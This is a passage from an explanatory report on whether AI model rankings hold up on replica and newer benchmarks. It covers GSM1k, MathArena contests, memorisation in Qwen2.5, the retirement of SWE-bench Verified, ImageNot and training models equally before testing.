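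The line can also fail if the new data change the shape of the clouds. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, whereas ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images. A line explained 93% of the variation with this noise, compared with 44% with ordinary noise. Their very simple theory predicted this improvement, though Miller and colleagues don't claim that the theory explains why fog gives such a clean line.

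### When better models do worse

On Camelyon17, a model's original score is a poor guide to its performance on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which models with higher original scores do worse there.

One of their experiments trained networks to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. Each digit's colour partly gave away the answer. The researchers mislabelled some of the training digits and trained the networks until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. In the new test data, the labels were clean and colour was a weaker clue. Networks with higher original accuracy also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were.

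The same reversal occurred with satellite images when the region partly predicted the label and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models in various configurations. Among models that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on the original data tended to have lower accuracy on the new data. Among models that had not memorised them all, the relationship was positive but weaker than with clean labels.

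To learn a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image, because the relevant features indicate the correct label. This makes the model sensitive to changes in those details. More training data don't necessarily help. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the new one.

This example shows that the order doesn't always survive, but its conditions are extreme. Far fewer than half of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and the builders of replicas try to keep clues such as colour and region the same. Sanyal and colleagues also cite work in which the original and new accuracies lie on a curve instead of a line. That matters less for rankings, since any curve that keeps rising preserves the order.

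### What has to be true for the order to survive

The split of a drop into adaptivity gap, distribution gap and sampling error applies to each model separately. Subtracting one model's split from another's shows what happens to the lead between them. If model A leads model B on the original test set, then

$$\text{lead on replica} = \text{original lead} - (I_A - I_B) - (H_A - H_B) - \text{sampling error},$$

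where $I$ is a model's adaptivity gap and $H$ is its distribution gap. Anything that affects both models equally drops out. Suppose A scores 90 and B scores 88, reuse has inflated both scores by 5 points, and the replica's items cost both models another 5. They score 80 and 78 on the replica. Their scores are badly wrong, but the order is right. If reuse had inflated B's score by only 2 points, B would score 81 and overtake A.

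For the ranking to survive, reuse has to inflate the models' scores by similar amounts. That is plausible when many developers tune similar models on a large test set and mostly ignore tiny gains. It is much less plausible when one team has tuned far harder than the rest, or when contamination has put test items in one model's training data but not another's.

The new items also have to be harder for all the models in roughly the same way. Models trained on the same data usually meet this condition on a close replica. The condition can fail when some models were pretrained on other data, when the new items require a different skill, or when the models rely on clues that are missing from the new data.

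Finally, the lead has to be large compared with the sampling error for paired comparisons on both test sets. This error depends on how many items the two models disagree on. Anyone with the models' answers to each item can count these disagreements before a replica exists, for a safety score as well as for accuracy. But finding out whether reuse has inflated one model's score more than another's usually requires new items.

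## Newly written questions for language models: GSM1k

Contamination is more likely to vary among language models than among the ImageNet classifiers in the 2019 replica study. Nearly all of those classifiers had learned from the same images, whereas each language model developer gathers its own training text and rarely publishes it. Developers use enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public test sets are also available, often with their answers.

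Finding a question in the training data doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French models, estimates that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open language model. OLMo-2 was 11 points more accurate on the leaked humanities questions than on the other humanities questions. But the gap was 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which a different organization trained. The leaked questions may be easier, or may have leaked into both models' training data.

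New questions avoid this problem because models trained before the questions were written cannot have seen them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to replicate GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, about 1,300 of which form the test set. Zhang and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and label data. They followed the example of the ImageNetV2 study and called their replica GSM1k.

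### Writing 1,205 problems by hand

In a typical GSM8k problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. A typical GSM1k problem is to work out what a street performer spends in a year if he breaks three guitar strings a week and each costs $3. All the problems in both sets need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

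The writers, all based in the United States, each saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that many steps. They could not use chatbots or paraphrase the examples. A second group then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, and language models do worse with large numbers, so the team dropped problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible. That left 1,205. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem.

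The team checked the match between GSM1k and GSM8k in three ways. First, 19 people who hadn't written any of the problems looked at sets of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and tried to spot the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% for guessing, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were no harder. But they solved only about 60 problems from each set in total, and the solvers varied enough that the check could have missed a difference of almost a fifth in solving speed.

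The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained on text from before GSM8k's release. Each model scored about the same on both sets. At least for GPT-2, this is weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult, because its largest version got only 0.9% of GSM8k and 0.7% of GSM1k right.

GSM1k may even be slightly easier than GSM8k. Discarding the third of candidate problems on which two people got different answers would have removed many ambiguous ones, and GSM8k still contains a few apparent errors. If GSM1k is easier, the drops in the models' scores understate how much their GSM8k scores were inflated.

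Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, suggests an easy further check, which is to train a simple text classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier did no better than chance, the sets would be well matched. If it succeeded, the features it relied on would show how they differ. Braun had not yet run this check.

### Drops of up to eight points

Zhang and colleagues scored 63 models in the spring and summer of 2024. Before each problem, the model saw five worked examples from GSM8k's training portion, and a program took the last number in its reply as its answer. These are some of the results, with ranks among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8k:

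| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | GSM8k rank | GSM1k rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 11 | 8 (tied) |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 12 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | 15 | 13 |
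| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 | 16 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 | 21 | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 25 | 28 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. For a model that scores about 75%, a gap of up to 3.4 points in either direction could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 63 models had drops that were statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

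Zhang and colleagues put more weight on families of models than on single results. All six of Microsoft's Phi models did worse on GSM1k, as did nine of Mistral's ten models. The exception was Mistral Large, the company's strongest. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed almost no drop on average, and several did better on the new problems.

The models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got half of GSM1k right, nearly as much as Llama-2-70B, a model 25 times its size.

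### How well the order held

Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between the two sets, but their table of results is enough to calculate one. The correlations below use the scores from their standard prompt (a prompt is the text a model receives before it answers):

| Models compared | Number | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.99 |
| Above 70% on GSM8k | 28 | 0.95 |
| Between 70% and 83% on GSM8k | 17 | 0.81 |

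The 63 models range from GPT-2, which solves almost nothing, to GPT-4o, so most pairs are easy to rank. The order is much less stable among the 17 models whose scores fall within an 11-point range.

Much of that instability is probably luck. The scores of these 17 models have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and each score has a standard error of a little over 1 point. If those errors were independent, scores on two equally good tests of this size would correlate at only about 0.87. But all the models answer the same problems, so the errors aren't fully independent, and scores on a perfect replica should correlate somewhat more strongly.

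A large part of the remaining disagreement comes from Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, a small model specially trained for maths, which fell from 12th to 20th of the 28 models. Its accuracy dropped by 7.2 points, about 4.5 standard errors, which is too much to be luck. Excluding it from the group of 17 raises rho from 0.81 to 0.88.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku rose the most, by five places each. Flash's rise, from 16th to 11th, may have more to do with how it phrased its answers than with their accuracy. The scoring program marked a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected form, such as "24.0" instead of "24", or if the reply ended with some other number. When people graded a few models' answers instead, Flash scored 89.6% on GSM8k and 90.1% on GSM1k, so most of its gain disappeared.

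Someone using GSM8k in 2024 to choose among the best models would therefore have made almost the same choice with GSM1k. But someone looking for a good small model might have picked Math-Shepherd over Claude 3 Haiku because it scored 4 points higher on GSM8k, although Haiku scored 2 points higher on GSM1k.

### Did the models memorise the test?

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in the models' own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. It tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For each model whose probabilities they could obtain, they averaged this measure over the GSM8k test problems:

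$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a problem and $c$ is its length in characters. Dividing by characters allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text also tended to have larger drops. Zhang and colleagues give 0.36 as the squared rank correlation in the abstract but as the correlation itself in the main text. The main text is probably right. A squared value of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6, which usually comes with a Kendall's tau of about 0.42, but they report a tau of 0.29. With a correlation of 0.36, differences in likelihood would account for only about 13% of the variation in the size of the drops, measured by rank.

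The measure is also indirect, because a model trained on a lot of maths will assign a higher probability to any school maths problem, whether or not that problem was in its training data. Comparing each model's probabilities for GSM8k with its probabilities for GSM1k would have been a better test.

Several models don't fit the pattern at all:

- Mixtral-8x22B gave the GSM8k text the lowest probability of any model tested, and its Instruct version gave it the highest. Their drops were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
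- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model, trained on synthetic data, to grade the steps of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grading passed on information about correct GSM8k solutions even if the problems never appeared in training.
- The Llemma models gave the text a high probability but had almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8k problems in it.

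Memorising test problems is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on data that resembles the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score, which is adaptive overfitting.

Training on similar problems is hard to judge because it can be legitimate. GSM8k includes about 7,500 problems meant for training. In experiments reported in *DCR* (2025), small models seem to have gained more from seeing those training problems than from seeing the test problems. *DCR* suggests that small models may have mostly learned how to solve such problems, while models with 7 billion or more parameters may have relied more on memory.

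If practice on such problems taught a model to solve school maths in general, its scores on GSM8k and GSM1k would rise equally. A gap between the scores appears only when the model has learned something that works on GSM8k but not on problems written to look just like it. A model drilled on thousands of school maths problems could therefore do equally well on both sets and still be poor at other kinds of reasoning, and GSM1k would not reveal that weakness.

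Later evidence of memorisation has similar limits. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination detector to four small open models. The detector flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8k problems, depending on the model, but under 10% of problems in two other reasoning sets. It flagged none in a version of GSM8k that kept the wording but changed the meaning of the arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the models had memorised GSM8k's text. That is plausible, but the unfamiliar operators could also have affected the detector.

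*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with model evaluations, cautions that the GSM1k study supports a concern about exposure to the test but does not rule out other explanations. Braun likewise points out that memorisation, an imperfect match between the two test sets and adaptation to GSM8k's style would each produce the same gap.

### Why the best models barely dropped

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models have small gaps. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

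Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the test problems and would get a share $a$ of all problems right without any memorisation. If the memorised problems are a random selection, its score rises by

$$m(1-a),$$

because memorising an answer helps only on problems the model would otherwise get wrong. If two models have each memorised a fifth of the test, one that would have scored 50% gains 10 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 2. With test sets of this size, a 2-point gap is within sampling error.

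The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how much of the test a model has memorised. If memorisation explained each gap entirely, Yi-6B-Chat would have memorised 12% of the test to gain 8 points, Phi-3-medium-128k 25% to gain 4.4, and Math-Shepherd 29% to gain 7.2. GPT-4o's tiny gap means that its GSM8k score was about right, but it doesn't show that its training data were uncontaminated.

This also helps explain why the top of the ranking was so stable. When models score close to 100%, even very unequal contamination can't move their scores far apart. Models in the middle have more room for inflated scores, and many of them have similar scores.

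### The same problems with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with an alternative prompt. It contained eight worked examples that did not come from GSM8k and asked for the answer in a slightly different form. They report that the general pattern across families stayed the same, which is true, but the gaps for individual models changed a lot:

| Model | Drop with standard prompt | Drop with alternative prompt |
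|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is the most extreme case. With the standard prompt, it scored only 18.7% on GSM8k and appeared to do better on the new problems. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8k and had the second-largest drop of all 63 models. The standard prompt evidently didn't elicit most of the model's ability, so the gap measured with that prompt was almost no evidence about overfitting.

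With the standard prompt, 17 models had drops too large to be explained by chance. Only five of them still did with the alternative prompt, along with seven models that hadn't before. A gap measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model. The other 12 drops weren't necessarily false alarms, though, since some of them shrank only slightly.

Averages over families are steadier. These are calculated from the published results:

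| Family | Models | Average drop, standard prompt | Average drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | 12 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Comparing model families with one another largely cancels any difference in difficulty between GSM8k and GSM1k. The Phi models lost 4.3 points more than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models with the standard prompt, and 2.7 more with the alternative. The Mistral models lost 2.8 and 1.3 points more, respectively. The evidence of overfitting to GSM8k is therefore fairly strong for Phi and weaker for Mistral, and for Llama 3 it depends almost entirely on the prompt.

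The alternative prompt differed from the standard one in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which mattered. For the model families with the largest gaps, they kept the alternative prompt's format but replaced its examples with two different selections of GSM8k problems. The choice of examples alone changed the results noticeably, but the broad pattern remained. They also varied the number of examples in the standard prompt from one to ten, and these families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k at almost every number.

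Changing the prompt altered the ranking more than changing the problems did. For the 28 strongest models, the rho between the GSM8k and GSM1k rankings is 0.95 with the standard prompt, as reported above, and 0.93 with the alternative prompt. The rho between the two prompts' rankings on GSM8k is only 0.84. There, the change of prompt moved the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 6th to 19th and Phi-3-mini-128k from 24th to 13th.

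The method of reading answers mattered just as much. Claude 3 Sonnet came last of the 28 models on GSM8k, with 71.9%, when a program extracted the answers, but it scored 92.6% when people read them, so its low rank had little to do with maths. In the 11 models that Zhang and colleagues checked this way, human reading changed some scores greatly but changed the gaps between GSM8k and GSM1k much less. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the only one of the 11 with a clear drop, lost 4.9 points by automatic scoring and 4.7 by human reading.

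Other studies of GSM8k have run into the same difficulty. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2025, rewrites GSM8k problems with new names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the GSM-Symbolic study and often found different drops in score. Phi-2's score fell by 11.6 points in the original study and 20.3 in the repeat, while Phi-3-mini-128k's fell by 4.3 and 1.3 respectively.

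### Release and later scores

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first so that it wouldn't leak into training data. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different lineages reached 95%. Testing closed models required sending the problems to outside companies, so they also set aside a few finished problems that no model had seen, to check for leaks later.

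GSM1k is now public. Co-author Jeff Da uploaded the test file to Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The page doesn't show when the file became public, so it is unclear whether the company met its deadline. Zhang and colleagues had promised the permissive MIT licence, but the licence field in the dataset's information file is blank, and Braun treats the problems as not free to redistribute.

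By the time of the release, GSM1k was too easy for the best models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, used GSM1k and had people read the answers:

| Model | GSM1k score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 95.7 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 95.6 ± 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.2 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 95.1 ± 1.2 |
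| Mistral Large 2 | 93.9 ± 1.4 |

The top five models are within 1.5 points of each other, so even a perfect replica could no longer rank them reliably. Llama 3.1 was the only open model above 95%, so the condition for an early release had not been met on this leaderboard.

Smaller models still show gaps. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, noticed that some general-purpose chat models called SDAR were beating their own specialised reasoning models on GSM8k. They suspected contamination and tested the SDAR models on GSM1k. These models write text in blocks, and Hu and colleagues tested two block sizes:

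| Model | Block size | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B-Chat | 32 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 2.2 |
| SDAR-8B-Chat | 64 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 5.1 |
| SDAR-4B-Chat | 32 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 3.6 |
| SDAR-4B-Chat | 64 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 6.7 |

The four versions kept their order, but the differences between them grew. On GSM8k the two 8B versions were practically tied, while on GSM1k the one with smaller blocks led by 3 points. Hu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of memorisation. But for both models the drop was about 3 points larger with the bigger blocks, so the way a model generates text seems to affect the drop too.

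Hu and colleagues also describe GSM1k as having no chance of being in existing training data. That was reasonable in 2024, but the assumption becomes less safe with every model trained after the release. A model that has trained on both test sets could score equally well on them, and the lack of a gap would look like evidence of no contamination.

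## Comparing old public benchmarks with newer items

Writing GSM1k cost about $150 per problem. It is cheaper to collect unseen questions that people already produce for other purposes, such as the new problems written for mathematics contests every year and the bugs programmers report every day. Several groups have therefore scored the same models on an old public test and on items published after the models were trained.

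These comparisons lack a matched replica. Nobody chose the 2025 contest problems to be as hard as the 2024 ones or to cover the same topics. A drop in scores may only mean that the new contest is harder, and an easier new contest can hide inflated scores on the old one. The order of the models is more informative, since a uniform change in difficulty doesn't affect it. But a change of topic may suit some models better than others, so a new order doesn't prove contamination.

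Dated items can also favor models released later, a problem that a private replica avoids. A contest held in February can't be in the training data of a model released in January, but it may be in that of a model released in May.

### Mathematics contests by year

*MathArena* (2025) scores models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. In spring 2025 it tested 30 models on 149 problems from five American contests. The best known, AIME, is a qualifying exam for USAMO, the national olympiad, which requires proofs. HMMT, BRUMO and SMT are run by universities and are harder than AIME.

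For AIME and HMMT, *MathArena* also compared models' 2024 and 2025 scores, using the human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a certain percentile got 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that got 50% in 2025 would be expected to get about 60% in 2024. Most models beat their expected AIME 2024 scores by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview did so by nearly 60%. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

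The adjustment assumes that whatever makes a contest harder for students makes it equally harder for models. ImageNetV2 gives reason to doubt this, since its images were harder than the original ones for models but not for people. The contrast between AIME and HMMT is more convincing because it involves the same models and the same two years.

Inflation that most models share changes their order little, but QwQ-32B-Preview's inflated AIME 2024 score would have made it look stronger relative to many of the models that outranked it on AIME 2025. It scored 33.3% on the 2025 test, which put it 27th of the 34 models in the full results.

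*MathArena* reports rank correlations between the different 2025 contests. Here are some of the 15 models that were current at the time, with their ranks in brackets (an equals sign marks a tie):

| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 91.7 (1) | 82.5 (=1) | 86.7 (=3) | 88.7 (1) |
| o3 (high) | 89.2 (2) | 77.5 (3) | 95.8 (1) | 87.7 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 (3) | 82.5 (=1) | 90.0 (2) | 84.9 (3) |
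| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.8 (6) | 62.5 (7) | 86.7 (=3) | 76.9 (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 (=8) | 41.7 (11) | 80.8 (8) | 67.0 (10) |
| o4-mini (low) | 61.7 (11) | 47.5 (10) | 65.8 (=13) | 68.9 (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 49.2 (=14) | 31.7 (=14) | 68.3 (=10) | 54.7 (15) |

Spearman's rho between the model rankings on any two of AIME, HMMT and SMT is above 0.97, and the top seven models are in the same order on AIME and SMT. This agreement is reassuring about AIME 2025, because the SMT organisers had not yet published their problems when the models were tested. However, a search found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, mostly of the easier ones.

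BRUMO's ranking agrees less well with the others, and its rho with HMMT is only 0.82. *MathArena* suggests that BRUMO's problems don't vary enough in difficulty, so the scores bunch together. Six of the 15 models scored between 65.8% and 68.3%, a range smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem out of 30 is worth.

With so few problems, chance can affect scores a lot. *MathArena* gives a 95% interval of ±2.7 points for o3's average over the four contests with numerical answers. This width is right if all 572 answers (143 problems, four attempts each) are independent, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the true interval could be up to twice as wide.

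### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

AIME 2024 shows that most models' scores were inflated. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found more direct evidence that exposure differs between model families. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics tests and asked them to continue. This is the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word:

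| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last part of the question, while Llama correctly answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after both models, Qwen correctly answered 2% and Llama 1%.

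A benchmark's age alone is a poor indicator of whether its problems were in a model's training data. Minerva Math dates from 2022, but neither Qwen model could complete more than one of its 272 problems.

The completion test undermines any ranking of Qwen2.5 against Llama on MATH-500, though it doesn't rank the models by ability. By the formula used for GSM1k, a model that would score 60% without memorisation gains 20 points if it has memorised the answers to half the test. That gain would erase most leads held by a rival that has memorised nothing.

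Contamination also misled researchers comparing training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and a program rewards its correct answers. Several studies found that even random or wrong rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500, though they did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, where only correct rewards gave steady gains.

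"Reasoning or Memorization?" concludes that the useless rewards only helped Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers. Contamination is probably the main cause of the gains, but the experiment changed the task as well as the model's prior exposure to the problems, since long sums are quite unlike contest problems. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B adapting to the chat format, in which it had done badly at first.

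### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs, using 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed the faulty ones.

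OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, which require different fixes.

One reason is that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't part of the stated problem.

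The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even though it covered only the hard ones. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group Epoch AI's own testing, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed all 82 problems could score at most about 84%, and the record was 80.9%, which left little room to separate the best models.

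The other reason is that models had already been exposed to some of the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced both for one problem from its ID number alone. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

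The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that only writes good code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned the release notes that described the missing detail. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points the record score had gained in the previous six months.

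Repairing the tests would not remove models' earlier exposure to the problems. New problems would, but any collected by the original procedure would probably have the same kind of faulty tests, just as ImageNetV2 reproduced the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce, so its audit can't show whether exposure changed the models' ranking. Its conclusion is also about the strongest models of early 2026, and a model that scored 70% was very probably better than one that scored 30%.

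A fair comparison of model rankings on old and new coding tasks has to run every model in the same set-up on both. *SWE-rebench* (2025) offers 294 tasks from 169 code projects, collected automatically to avoid contamination. But it points out that published SWE-bench scores come from teams that used different prompts, tools and numbers of retries. A model could therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks just because one team built better software around it. Epoch AI found that upgrading its own set-up in February 2026 raised scores significantly on the same problems.

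### Order across very different data

Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether model rankings can survive a complete change of data, using ImageNot, a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as they could. If rankings can survive that, small differences between an old test and a new one should matter less.

ImageNot consists of pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, in 1,000 classes that don't appear in ImageNet. Each class contains the 1,000 images whose captions best matched the class's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network correctly identified whether a picture came from ImageNet or ImageNot 97% of the time. For CIFAR-10 and its replica, the best network was right 53% of the time.

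The researchers then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each so that uneven tuning couldn't push a design toward its expected rank. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements relative to AlexNet, the weakest of the nine, were also almost proportionally the same on both datasets.

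This is strong evidence that the big advances on ImageNet weren't specific to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about small leads, because the nine designs are milestones and most differ widely in accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10 several times, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

Similar evidence comes from language processing. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, on library documents that other AI models wrote after the embedding models were released. The models' ranking carried over to two collections of human-written material better than their absolute scores did.

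Every design tested on ImageNot learned from the same training data, whereas language models are trained very differently from one another, and their order varies far more between benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged only 0.52, so on average two benchmarks put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MathQA, had a tau of 0.55.

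### Giving every model the same preparation

A model trained on a type of question can outscore a better model that wasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't use the test items themselves and isn't cheating. But they argue it may explain why one family of models seems superior to another.

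To remove the difference, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it. They tried three training settings for each combination of model and benchmark and kept the best result, which left 1,464 trained models. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks:

| | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
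| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in a different order | 24% | 12% |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores that one factor explains | 70% | 86% |

Preparing the models equally removed about half the disagreements, so uneven preparation seems to be a major cause of reordering. The last row fits the one-skill model that Recht and colleagues used to explain ImageNetV2, since a single underlying ability accounts for most of the differences between language models once they have all been trained for the test.

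The extra training seems to reveal an existing order among models rather than simply making them all more alike. Before giving the models any extra training, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured how well each one predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen. For base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training (an average tau of 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51, but instruction training itself tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

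"Preparation" here includes learning the expected answer format as well as the subject. A model may know the answer but be marked wrong because it doesn't give it in the expected form, and a few thousand examples would fix that too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Training models on the training examples before testing them also doesn't address contamination, because a model that has memorised test answers can still reproduce them afterwards. The method measures how good a model could become at a task, which helps people who plan to adapt a model, but people who plan to use one as it is still need to know how it ranks without extra training. The experiment included no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and some companies don't easily allow customers to train their models further.

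*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training examples by using a form of reinforcement learning, and reports a similar rise in agreement between GSM8k and MathQA. *Leaderboard Incentives* considers how developers would respond, and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its own strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one such outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

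### Near-tied models

Models with almost equal scores can change places even when two rankings agree well overall. Zheng and Yang (*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, 2026) measured how often this happens when only the mix of items changes.

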